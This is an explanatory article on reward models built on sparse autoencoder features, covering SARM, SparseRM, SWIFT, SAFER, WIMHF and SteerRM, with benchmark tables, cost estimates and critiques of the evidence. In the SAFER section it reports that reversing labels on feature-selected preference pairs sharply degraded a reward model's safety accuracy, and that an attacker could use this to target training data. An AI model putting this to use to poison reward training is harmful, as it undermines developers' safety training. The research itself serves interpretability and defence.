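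### From SAE to reward model

In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues remove all backbone layers above the SAE. They also drop the SAE's decoder and connect a linear head directly to the feature activations. The reward is

r(x, y) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the final token and wᵢ is its weight in the head. If an answer had just three active features, with activations of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, its reward would be 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2.

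With the 8B backbone, at most 192 of the sum's 65,536 terms (0.3%) are non-zero for any answer. These terms add up to the reward exactly, whereas an SAE can break down a dense head's score only approximately. A developer can also change how much a feature counts by editing its weight.

Zhang and colleagues train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on the 80,000 preference pairs in the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2. They go through the pairs three times in batches of 512, for about 470 updates. They update the head and all the backbone layers below the encoder but keep the encoder frozen.

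The TopK step is what distinguishes this model from a dense head. An active feature's value is zᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b), where x is the hidden state, eᵢ the feature's encoder vector and b a constant vector. As long as the same features stay active, the reward is therefore

r = (sum of wᵢeᵢ over the active features) · (x − b)

For any given set of active features, this is a dense head with one fixed weight vector. SARM thus works like a large collection of dense heads, and the features an answer activates determine which one applies. Without the TopK step, all answers would share one weight vector, and a plain linear head could compute the same scores.

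### The RewardBench 2 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), an Allen Institute for AI benchmark with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and passes if the one correct answer scores highest, so guessing would pass 25% of the time.

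- Factuality tests whether the reward model notices errors, including subtle ones deep inside a long answer.
- Precise instruction following uses constraints that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Math covers questions from middle school to college level.
- Safety tests whether the reward model correctly prefers refusing or complying when a request may be harmful.
- Focus pairs a good answer with three that respond to a slightly different question.

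The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, by more than the correct answers' scores differ from each other. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Most decent reward models produced about equally good policies, but the policies were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. A high RewardBench 2 score is therefore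 good evidence that a reward model will work well for best-of-n sampling, but weak evidence that it will work well for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained no policy with SARM in either the preprint or the published version.

### SARM's scores

SARM-4B, the version with the 8B backbone, scored 73.6, the highest overall score in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. It is named for the 4.3 billion parameters that remain after the cut. SARM-2B and SARM-3B come from the 3B backbone, cut at layers 14 and 21 respectively.

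| Reward model | Parameters | Overall | Average without Ties | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3B | 73.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not public | 72.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5B | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7B | 64.2 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0B | 62.5 | 63.8 | 56.0 |

Skywork-Llama-8B is the closest match to SARM-4B, since it is a conventional reward model from the team that made the training pairs. SARM-4B scores 1.8 points higher with 57% of the parameters. Most of this lead comes from Ties, and the average difference on the other five domains is 0.7 points. The two smaller SARM models do worse on Ties than on most other domains, so sparse features may not explain the lead there, though they could help if equally good answers activate the same features.

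The lead could also be chance. With so few prompts in some domains, an overall score near 73 has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the noise, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page has per-prompt results from 188 test subjects that could be used for this. The scores do show that a reward model can have half its layers removed and pass everything through 192 active features without scoring below ordinary 8B reward models.

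However, SARM-4B was never the best model on the full leaderboard. In *SARM*, the page that accompanies the released weights, Zhang, Shi and colleagues reported that it was in 18th place on December 11, 2025, with a score of 73.79. It was still 18th in the April 2026 version of the paper by Malik and colleagues, where Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was first with 84.1. The smaller 3B model from that newer Skywork series scored 74.7. A 2025 blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, describes another variant of the 8B model beating all others on six benchmarks, including this one.

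The comparison by Zhang and colleagues depended on which models they selected. They included a 70B reward model by Malik and colleagues that scored 72.2, but not another 70B model by the same team that scored 76.1. They also listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.8, while the later table lists it at 79.5. Malik and colleagues test generative judges like Gemini with two kinds of prompt and report the better result, which may explain some of the difference.

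### Tests of the encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the SAE contributes to SARM-4B by replacing the SAE's encoder, first with a random one of the same size and then with one trained on the hidden states of ordinary tokens.

| Encoder | Overall | Average without Ties | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ends of sentences (SARM-4B) | 73.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| Trained on ordinary tokens | 71.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
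| Random | 68.4 | 69.1 | 64.9 |

The version with a random encoder scored 5.2 points lower than SARM-4B, a gap too large for the choice of test prompts to explain, so the learned features seem to help. The effect is still moderate. SARM-4B falls 26.4 points short of a perfect score and the random version falls 31.6 points short, so the trained encoder removes about 16% of the shortfall. Selecting directions in SparseRM removed a somewhat larger share.

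The case for training on sentence endings is weaker. The 2.1-point advantage is less than twice the standard error, more than half of it comes from Ties, and the token-level version did better on Safety (92.9 against 91.3). Zhang and colleagues report only one run per version, so chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty from the prompts.

### Tests of depth, width and sparsity

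Zhang and colleagues varied the SAE's position on the 3B backbone:

| Layer of the SAE | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 7 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 53.6 |
| 14 | 62.5 |
| 21 | 64.2 |
| 28 | 62.9 |

A reward model cut a quarter of the way up the backbone scores not far above chance. Scores improve quickly up to the middle layer and change little after that, so Zhang and colleagues chose the middle layer to save computation. The experiment changes two things together, since a reward model cut at layer 7 has less refined hidden states and also only seven layers to train. They did not repeat the test on the 8B backbone, where the best depth may be different.

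The width and sparsity of the SAE had little effect on the score. It stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 when the number of features was 8 to 32 times the hidden size, and between 62.0 and 62.9 when k was between 48 and 240. All of these differences are small enough to be noise. A developer could therefore use k = 48 instead of 144 and have a third as many terms to inspect for each answer, though the score would be about half a point lower.

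The scores for layer 28 and for the widest SAE are identical in every domain except Safety, where they are 85.50 and 85.55. These are two different models, so one row probably contains a copying mistake, and the apparent decline from layer 21 to layer 28 may not be real.

### The missing dense head

One could measure what the SAE adds by cutting the 8B backbone at layer 16, attaching a plain linear head and training it on the same 80,000 pairs with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test, so SARM-4B's good score could come from the training recipe, and the SAE could contribute little or even lower the score.

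The random encoder may come close to this control, a dense head. The paper describes it as a randomly initialised linear layer with the same number of parameters. If it has no TopK step, this layer and the linear head together amount to one dense head, and 68.4 is roughly the score a dense head would get. If it has the TopK step, the test compares learned sparse features with random sparse features, and we still don't know how a dense head would do.

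Full-depth dense heads provide some indirect evidence. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the backbone of SARM-4B. Their best model trained on a Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs scored 70.5. Skywork's own models on this backbone scored 73.1 for the original release and 71.8 for version 0.2, compared with 73.6 for SARM-4B. Different teams' choices thus change a dense head's score by up to 2.6 points, more than SARM-4B's 1.8-point lead over Skywork's version 0.2.

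Several of these choices could have favored SARM. Zhang and colleagues trained for three epochs, and Malik and colleagues found that more than one epoch sometimes helps. The starting model matters even more. With the same Skywork data, a dense head on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 3.8 points higher than one on Tulu 3 8B SFT, although both models come from the same base model. The evidence fits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adding interpretability does not reduce quality. Supporting their further claim that SARM outperforms conventional reward models would require comparing it with the dense head at layer 16.

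### Changes in what a feature means

An SAE feature gets its meaning from the texts that activate it. Freezing the encoder fixes the vector that SARM compares with the hidden state, but reward training changes the layers that turn text into hidden states. After training, the same feature could be active on different texts.

For example, suppose an SAE has two features with encoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the stronger one is active (k = 1). At first, feature 1 is active on recipes and feature 2 on legal text, and their head weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The chosen answer in a preference pair is a polite refusal with the hidden state (0.4, 0.9). Feature 2 is active, so the score is 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45.

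The Bradley-Terry loss pushes this score up. Because only feature 2 is active, the gradient can raise the score only by lowering the second number in the hidden state or by changing feature 2's weight in the head. Once that number drops below 0.4, feature 1 becomes active instead of feature 2, and the score jumps from −0.2 to 0.2. From then on, training increases the first number. The recipe feature has become a feature for polite refusals, although its encoder vector has not changed.

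In SARM-4B, 192 features contribute to the score, so turning one on or off changes it much less. But nothing in the second stage prevents such changes. The loss has no reconstruction term and no penalty for moving away from the original hidden states.

The low learning rate (4 × 10⁻⁶) and small number of updates (about 470) are reasons to expect limited drift. The random encoder also did worse than the trained one, which suggests that the lower layers cannot easily give any feature a new meaning. Still, the random encoder reached 93% of SARM-4B's score using features that had no learned meaning at the start, so a good benchmark score does not show that the original meanings survived.

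Zhang and colleagues avoid the most obvious error by labelling features after reward training, so the labels describe how the features behave in the finished SARM. Drift could still undermine the assumption that each feature represents a single concept, because the objective that shaped the features no longer applies once reward training begins. A developer also can't reuse labels from the original language model without checking them.

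Anyone with the weights could measure the drift. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in a second page titled *SARM*, released a checkpoint whose name indicates that it was saved after SAE training and before reward training. Running the same answers through this checkpoint and the final reward model would show how many of the 192 active features stay the same. Two unrelated sets of this size would share fewer than one feature on average, so even a modest overlap would be informative. Researchers could also label the features in both models and compare the descriptions.

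Another way to avoid drift is to apply the SAE after reward training. *SAFER* (2025) describes using an SAE to split a finished reward model's hidden states into features related to safety. The layers below the SAE no longer change, so the features don't either. However, the SAE only helps people examine the model. The reward still comes from the original head, and it can't be written as an exact sum of feature contributions.

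### Comparison with the frozen-backbone design

SparseRM has no drift of this kind because reward training does not change its hidden states. However, its head can use only the information that the frozen backbone provides, whereas SARM can train its lower layers to put information about preferences into the features. This may be why sparse activations work well in SARM but did worse than projections in SparseRM.

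The table compares SparseRM on Gemma 2 9B with SARM on Llama 3.1 8B.

| | SparseRM | SARM-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone during reward training | Frozen | Lower 16 layers change |
| SAE | Published, trained on all kinds of tokens | Trained for this purpose, on ends of sentences |
| Part of the SAE used for scoring | 256 decoder directions | The whole encoder |
| Input to the head | 256 numbers, nearly all non-zero | 65,536 numbers, at most 192 non-zero |
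| Head | One hidden layer | Linear |
| Weights changed by reward training | About 130,000 | At least 3.5 billion |
| Preference pairs | About 1,000 per task | 80,000 |

"Sparse" refers to the selection of directions in SparseRM and to the head's input in SARM. Only SARM's score is a plain sum of feature contributions.

SparseRM and SARM are also lightweight in different ways. SparseRM changes so few weights that several reward models can share one backbone, each with its own small head. SARM requires ordinary fine-tuning of half a language model (40 GPU-hours on A100 chips, plus the SAE), and each new SARM needs its own copy of those layers. SARM saves compute at scoring time because an answer passes through 16 layers instead of 32, but a dense head at layer 16 would give the same saving.

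## What the small reward head saves

To build and use a reward model, developers have to collect labelled preference pairs, train the weights, and run the model on every answer it scores. If the design uses an SAE, someone has to train that too. SparseRM trains very few weights but saves much less on scoring. Nearly all of its savings come from freezing the backbone.

### Trained parameters

With 256 projections and 512 hidden units, the exact number of weights and biases in SparseRM's head is

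256 × 512 + 512 + 512 + 1 = 132,097

The reward head has about 0.0014% as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, which has 9.2 billion. Liu and colleagues claim only that SparseRM trains less than 1% as many parameters as the reward models they compare it with, which use LoRA and so don't train the whole backbone either. Rank-16 LoRA corrections to every weight matrix in Gemma 2 9B's layers would have about 54 million parameters, and the head has 0.24% as many.

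Training with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per trained weight, which comes to 2 MB for the head, 0.9 GB for the LoRA corrections and 148 GB for the full model. Liu and colleagues had two A40 GPUs with 96 GB between them, too little for full fine-tuning of this kind. LoRA and SparseRM each need another 18 GB for the frozen backbone, so LoRA already provides most of the memory saving.

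SparseRM's main advantage over LoRA is speed. A frozen backbone always produces the same hidden state for the same text, so it has to process each training answer only once. The hidden states of 2,000 answers fit in 29 MB, and the head can train on them for any number of epochs without the backbone. LoRA has to run every answer through the backbone again in each epoch.

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much time small reward models save compared with fine-tuned language models. The small models were trained on embeddings, which are vectors that a frozen Gemma 2B had computed in advance. The times cover training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000.

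| Reward model | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LightGBM) on embeddings | CPU | 8 s |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | CPU | 28 s |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | V100 GPU | 33 s |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | V100 GPU | 879 s |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | V100 GPU | 4,755 s |

On the same GPU, the small network was 144 times as fast as Gemma 2B with LoRA. This comparison leaves out the time needed to compute the embeddings, but many experiments can reuse them. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in about 22 hours on one CPU server.

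### Labelled pairs

Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on only about 1,000 preference pairs per task to simulate a shortage of data. The competing reward models were trained on the same pairs, so the results don't show that SparseRM needs fewer labels than they do.

Sun and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%. A stronger reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. When labels were few or very noisy, the small models on embeddings did as well as or better than fine-tuned Gemma 2B. On harmlessness data, they performed comparably in all conditions. On helpfulness data, Gemma 2B did better overall and improved more with additional and more accurate labels.

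A frozen backbone can therefore save labels when they are scarce, but it may limit accuracy when they are plentiful. The SAE doesn't seem to contribute to this saving. The models by Sun and colleagues had no SAE, and a dense head trained on the same 1,000 pairs as SparseRM was about as accurate.

### Computation per answer

Scoring an answer with SparseRM still requires a forward pass through the backbone up to the chosen layer. That is about three quarters of the layers in Gemma 2 9B and about half in the other two backbones. For a prompt and answer of 500 tokens, the 9B backbone would take roughly 3 trillion multiplications, while the projections and the head would add about one million. A smaller head therefore can't noticeably reduce the compute needed for scoring.

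Other reward models with a small head on a frozen language model also have to run that language model. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), which rates questions about research papers, puts small Transformer heads on a frozen gpt-oss-20b. The heads need only 300 MB of GPU memory, but the 20-billion-parameter model underneath has to process every input.

SARM roughly halves the computation per token by dropping the upper half of the backbone. When Zhang and colleagues cut the 3B backbone at its middle layer, the model shrank from 3.35 to 1.95 billion parameters, including the encoder, and lost almost no benchmark score. The encoder is large, but it runs only on the final token, so it adds about 0.02% to the computation for a 500-token input.

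### Reusing the policy's hidden states

The forward pass adds almost no compute when the policy is also the backbone, because the head can reuse the hidden states that the policy computed while writing the answer. Only the last token may need an extra step, since the model normally stops after choosing it without processing it. This approach suits best-of-n sampling well because the policy's weights stay fixed.

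Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a reward model called SWIFT for this purpose. For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. A linear layer computes two numbers from it, a reward r and a gate g between 0 and 1. The score of the answer is the average reward weighted by the gates:

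R = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_T r_T) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

If an answer had two tokens with rewards of 2 and −1 and gates of 0.9 and 0.1, its score would be 1.7, because the second token's low gate would shrink its contribution to −0.1.

On Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 weights, two for each number in the joined vector. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers each. A program labels each answer by comparing its final result with the known solution, so no human judges are needed. Because "correct" means the same thing for every question, SWIFT can use a simpler loss, and it uses binary cross-entropy, which worked badly for SparseRM.

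The table gives the share of questions answered correctly with best-of-n, averaged over three language models and over n = 4, 16 and 64. Eurus-7B is a conventional reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on the same questions. The reward model Skywork-Llama-8B served as the closest match to SARM-4B.

| Dataset | Skywork-Llama-8B | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
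| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.2 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

Eurus-7B is the fairer comparison because it was trained on the same questions as SWIFT. SWIFT beat it on all five datasets with less than 0.005% as many parameters, though the lead on GSM8K is too small to mean much. A version of SWIFT with about 33,000 weights, using only four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 74.5 on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6 for the full version.

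These tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, so the results may not carry over to preferences about tone or helpfulness. SWIFT also has to be trained separately for each language model and needs access to that model's internal states. For models that provide only output scores, Guo and colleagues trained a variant on those scores, and its average on MATH fell to 52.8.

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), a successor, uses fewer hidden states and a somewhat larger network. It takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and passes the sequence through a two-layer Transformer with about 2 million parameters. Li and Zhu tested it by having it choose the best of eight answers from four sizes of Qwen3 on four mathematics benchmarks. It matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations. A 7-billion-parameter reward model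 specialised in mathematics did better on the harder benchmarks, especially the AIME competition problems, but HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K.

Li and Zhu also tested a text-only version of their verifier. It was barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones for the same problem (0.519, where guessing gives 0.5). HSRM's accuracy therefore comes from the hidden states, as one would expect if the policy's computation already contains information about whether an answer is right.

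### When the policy changes

Training the policy changes its hidden states for the same text, so a reward head trained on the earlier states may score that text inaccurately. To avoid this, a developer can keep the original backbone for scoring or update the head along with the policy.

Liu and colleagues keep the original backbone and run every generated answer through it again. Because they train the policy with LoRA, they could in principle recover the original weights by switching off the LoRA corrections, without keeping a second copy in memory. They would still need the extra forward pass, but it takes less time than generating the answer because the backbone can process all the tokens in parallel.

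SparseRM would need this extra pass even before the first policy update. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the policy writes a correct and an incorrect answer, each labelled, in a single reply. The hidden states of the second answer therefore depend on the first answer and on the label "Incorrect answer". SparseRM was trained on prompts followed by a single answer, so it has to process each answer again in that form.

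In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the head instead. Their system, R2M, feeds the policy's latest hidden states into a conventional reward model through a small attention module. After each policy update, R2M trains this module and the reward head on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, while the reward model's backbone stays frozen. Collecting the hidden states requires no extra computation, since the policy already computes them during its own training.

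R2M's gains in the experiments depended on this updating. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. R2M reached 34.5%, but only 24.4% when the module and head stayed fixed. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. But the fixed version had apparently never learned to use the policy's hidden states, so its result doesn't measure how quickly a trained head such as SparseRM's would become outdated.

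R2M also needs more compute than the other designs here. At the size Huang and colleagues report, the attention module would have about 34 million weights for this policy, and the conventional 8B reward model still has to run on every answer. R2M saves only the compute needed to retrain that reward model during reinforcement learning.

### Preparing the SAE

Zhang and colleagues report that training SARM's SAE took 40 GPU-hours on RTX 3090s and training the reward model took 40 on A100s. An A100 is several times as fast as a 3090, so the SAE probably took much less than half of the total computation. Zhang and colleagues say that SAE training adds computation a conventional reward model doesn't need, but far less than reward training takes.

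Liu and colleagues used published SAEs instead of training their own, which limited their choice of layers. If a layer between 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B had worked equally well, they could have shortened every scoring pass.

A team whose backbone has no published SAE would have to train one. For a single task with 1,000 pairs, this could easily take more compute than the fine-tuning that SparseRM is meant to avoid. Gemma 2B with LoRA took 1.3 hours on 10,000 samples in the test by Sun and colleagues. Scaling that to a 9B model and 1,000 pairs suggests roughly an hour on the same kind of GPU, compared with 40 hours for SARM's SAE on a 3090. The SAE could serve many later tasks, but a frozen backbone with a dense head for each task could also do that without an SAE.

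### The SAE's share of the savings

The table compares the main designs. An extra pass means running a language model on an answer after the policy has written it.

| Reward model | SAE | Trained weights | Extra pass for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseRM on Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 132,097 | About three quarters of the backbone |
| SARM-4B | Yes | At least 3.5 billion | Half of the original backbone |
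| Small network by Sun and colleagues | No | Under 0.6 million | None if the policy supplies the embeddings |
| SWIFT on Llama 3.1 8B | No | About 270,000 | None in best-of-n |
| HSRM | No | About 2 million | None in best-of-n |

Freezing the backbone lets developers train so few weights and store hidden states for reuse. The SAE only makes an already small head smaller. A dense head with the same 512 hidden units would take in all 3,584 numbers of Gemma 2 9B's hidden state and have 1,836,033 weights. SparseRM's head has about one-fourteenth as many, but the difference is less than 0.02% of the backbone's weights. Projecting the hidden state onto 256 random directions would shrink the head just as much without an SAE.

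In SARM, the SAE only adds to the computation, because a dense head at the same layer would save as much computation without an encoder. A developer therefore has reason to use an SAE only if its features make the score easier to understand or more reliable on new kinds of answers.

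## Reading and editing the features behind a score

If an SAE makes a score easier to understand, people should be able to see which features produced the score and correct it when one of those features causes an error. SARM allows both directly. Researchers have also used SAEs to examine and repair ordinary reward models and the preference data used to train them.

### Attribution in a linear head

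In SARM, each feature adds its activation times its weight to the score. Zhang and colleagues give the weights and labels of ten features, including these:

| Feature | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 36785 | Guidance and support | +3.60 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 × 10⁻⁴ |
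| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 × 10⁻⁴ |

Only the gap between two scores matters for a preference, so the most useful attribution multiplies each weight by the difference in activation. Suppose someone asks how to steal a credit card number, and the two answers have these (invented) activations:

| Feature | Refusal | Compliant answer | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60427 | 400 | 50 | 350 × 0.000706 = 0.25 |
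| 17289 | 0 | 300 | −300 × −0.000877 = 0.26 |

Together, the two features put the refusal 0.51 ahead. A feature with the same activation in both answers would contribute equally to both scores, so it would not explain the preference.

The attribution is exact, but it covers only the last step of the computation, not how the 16 layers below the SAE turned the text into these activations. The list of terms can also be long, since two answers with 192 active features each can differ in as many as 384. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of a typical gap comes from the few largest terms, so it is unclear whether a short list would be a fair summary.

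### Changing the weight of a safety feature

Editing SARM's weights requires no retraining. Multiplying a feature's weight w by a constant c changes the score by (c − 1) · w · z, where z is the feature's activation. If the feature is inactive on an answer, that answer's score stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested how changing the weight of one safety feature affects scores. They used the safety pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, to find the feature most strongly associated with chosen answers. They then multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the answers in RewardBench 2 again. The scores of correct answers to safety prompts clearly rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed.

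This is evidence that the feature is selective, since Zhang and colleagues chose it on one dataset and it was active mainly on good safety answers in another. The rise itself was guaranteed, because a larger positive weight raises the score of any answer on which the feature is active.

Raising a good answer's score improves accuracy only if it moves that answer above a bad answer to the same prompt. If a good answer scores 0.8 and a bad one 1.4, adding 0.3 to the good answer leaves the ranking wrong. If the good answer already scored higher, the ranking was already right. SARM-4B ranked 91.3% of the safety prompts correctly before the edit, so the edit could have fixed at most 8.7% of them.

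The edit could also cause new errors. Zhang and colleagues grouped the rejected safety answers with all the non-safety answers, so a rise in the scores of bad safety answers could be hard to see. Some safety prompts in RewardBench 2 are harmless requests, and a heavier weight on a refusal feature could make the reward model score a refusal above a helpful reply. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy after the edit, so its net effect is unknown.

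### Tracing a fault to preference pairs

The feature ranking in this test comes from *SAFER*, which shares several authors with *SARM*. *SAFER* used features to find the preference pairs from which a reward model learns about safety.

They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the hidden states. For each feature, they summed the activations at the ends of sentences, separately for all chosen answers (h⁺) and all rejected answers (h⁻), and computed

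s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from ranking too high. If C is 100, a feature with sums of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with sums of 3 and 1 scores 0.02. Unlike SparseRM's separation score, this score depends on how strongly a feature is active.

GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team kept 32 features with a rating of 5. As a check, people rated 500 random features on the same scale. They agreed exactly with GPT-4o on over 80%, and no two ratings of the same feature differed by more than two points.

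The team then gave each preference pair a safety score, which was higher when the chosen answer activated the safe features more, and the unsafe features less, than the rejected answer did. To test these scores, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring 5% of pairs and trained new reward models. The table compares the 1B model's accuracy on the original RewardBench under this and other ways of choosing which labels to reverse.

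| Method for choosing the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random choice | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest gap in the original reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Ratings by GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| SAFER's features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing the pairs chosen by features damaged safety the most and did not damage chat. Reversing pairs chosen by reward gap damaged both, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings failed to identify the pairs that mattered for safety. The features therefore identify safety-related training data quite precisely. The team acknowledges that an attacker with access to the training data could also use them to target that data.

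Developers would more likely want to clean the data, but cleaning had a smaller effect. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3B model. When 2 to 10% of pairs were removed at random, the 1B model's accuracy ranged from 91.2 to 93.0, so its 1.9-point gain from cleaning is only slightly larger than the variation from random removal.

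The team also multiplied one safety feature's activation by five. The scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. As in SARM's editing test, the edit mainly affected the relevant answers, but the team doesn't report whether it changed any rankings.

### Preferences in the feedback data

SAFER looks for features related to a known concern. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, which looks for preferences without a list of candidates. WIMHF analyses the preference data itself, so it needs no reward model.

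WIMHF converts both answers in a pair into text embeddings, subtracts one from the other and trains an SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 features, with about four active per pair, so a person can read the whole list. GPT-5 describes each feature after comparing the answers in five pairs where that feature is strong. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant.

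Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The datasets include votes by users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
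| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's users dislike refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer them for harmful requests. Developers often mix the two datasets, which gives a reward model contradictory examples. Even a reward model that correctly learns the preferences in LMArena's data could learn to penalise refusals. After Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in that data, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

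The 32 features capture much, but not all, of what predicts the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned 3B reward model reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

In one dataset, annotators wrote why they preferred an answer. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. The estimated effects are still correlations. Movva and colleagues point out that a language model can learn from a feature even if that feature didn't cause the annotators' choices.

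LMArena's users chose formatted answers more often even with length held constant, so what looks like a reward model's bias toward formatting may be a correct prediction of its annotators' choices. The preference for formatting becomes a problem when it outweighs correctness.

### Suppressing formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, reduce this preference in finished reward models without retraining them. They target Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Their method has four steps:

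1. GPT-4.1 mini writes 500 answers in Markdown and makes a plain copy of each by removing only the markup.
2. The reward model reads both versions, and published SAEs convert its hidden states into features.
3. Sun and colleagues rank features by how much stronger they are on the Markdown versions and how consistent this difference is. They keep the top ten.
4. When the reward model scores a new answer, the SAEs' encoders compute the features, the ten selected ones are set to zero, and the decoders rebuild the hidden states for the layers above.

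They tested SteerRM on six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench has three levels of difficulty, which depend on formatting. The correct answer usually has better formatting in Easy pairs, both answers have the same formatting in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has better formatting in Hard pairs. The first two rows of the table are averages over the six models, and the rest are for the Tulu 3 model.

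| Reward model | Features removed | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six | None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| Average of six | Ten of its own | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Tulu 3 | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| Tulu 3 | Ten of its own | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| Tulu 3 | Ten from a Skywork model | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |

On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs. Some loss on Easy pairs is expected, because formatting no longer helps the reward model find the correct answer. The fall of about one point on Normal pairs measures the damage better, since formatting gives no advantage there. Overall accuracy hardly changed. SteerRM therefore makes a reward model less dependent on formatting, but not noticeably better at judging content.

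Most of the preference for formatting also remained, as the gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 42 points to about 30. When Sun and colleagues removed up to 50 features from a Skywork reward model, the three levels moved closer together, which suggests that the bias is spread over many more than ten features. However, overall accuracy peaked at 30 features and fell when they removed more.

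The last row of the table shows the risk of reusing a feature list for another reward model. Reusing features chosen for a Skywork reward model nearly doubled Tulu 3's accuracy on Hard pairs but lowered it by 10 points on Normal pairs. The two reward models share an architecture and an SAE, but their scores depend on the same features to different degrees.

### SAEs from the base model

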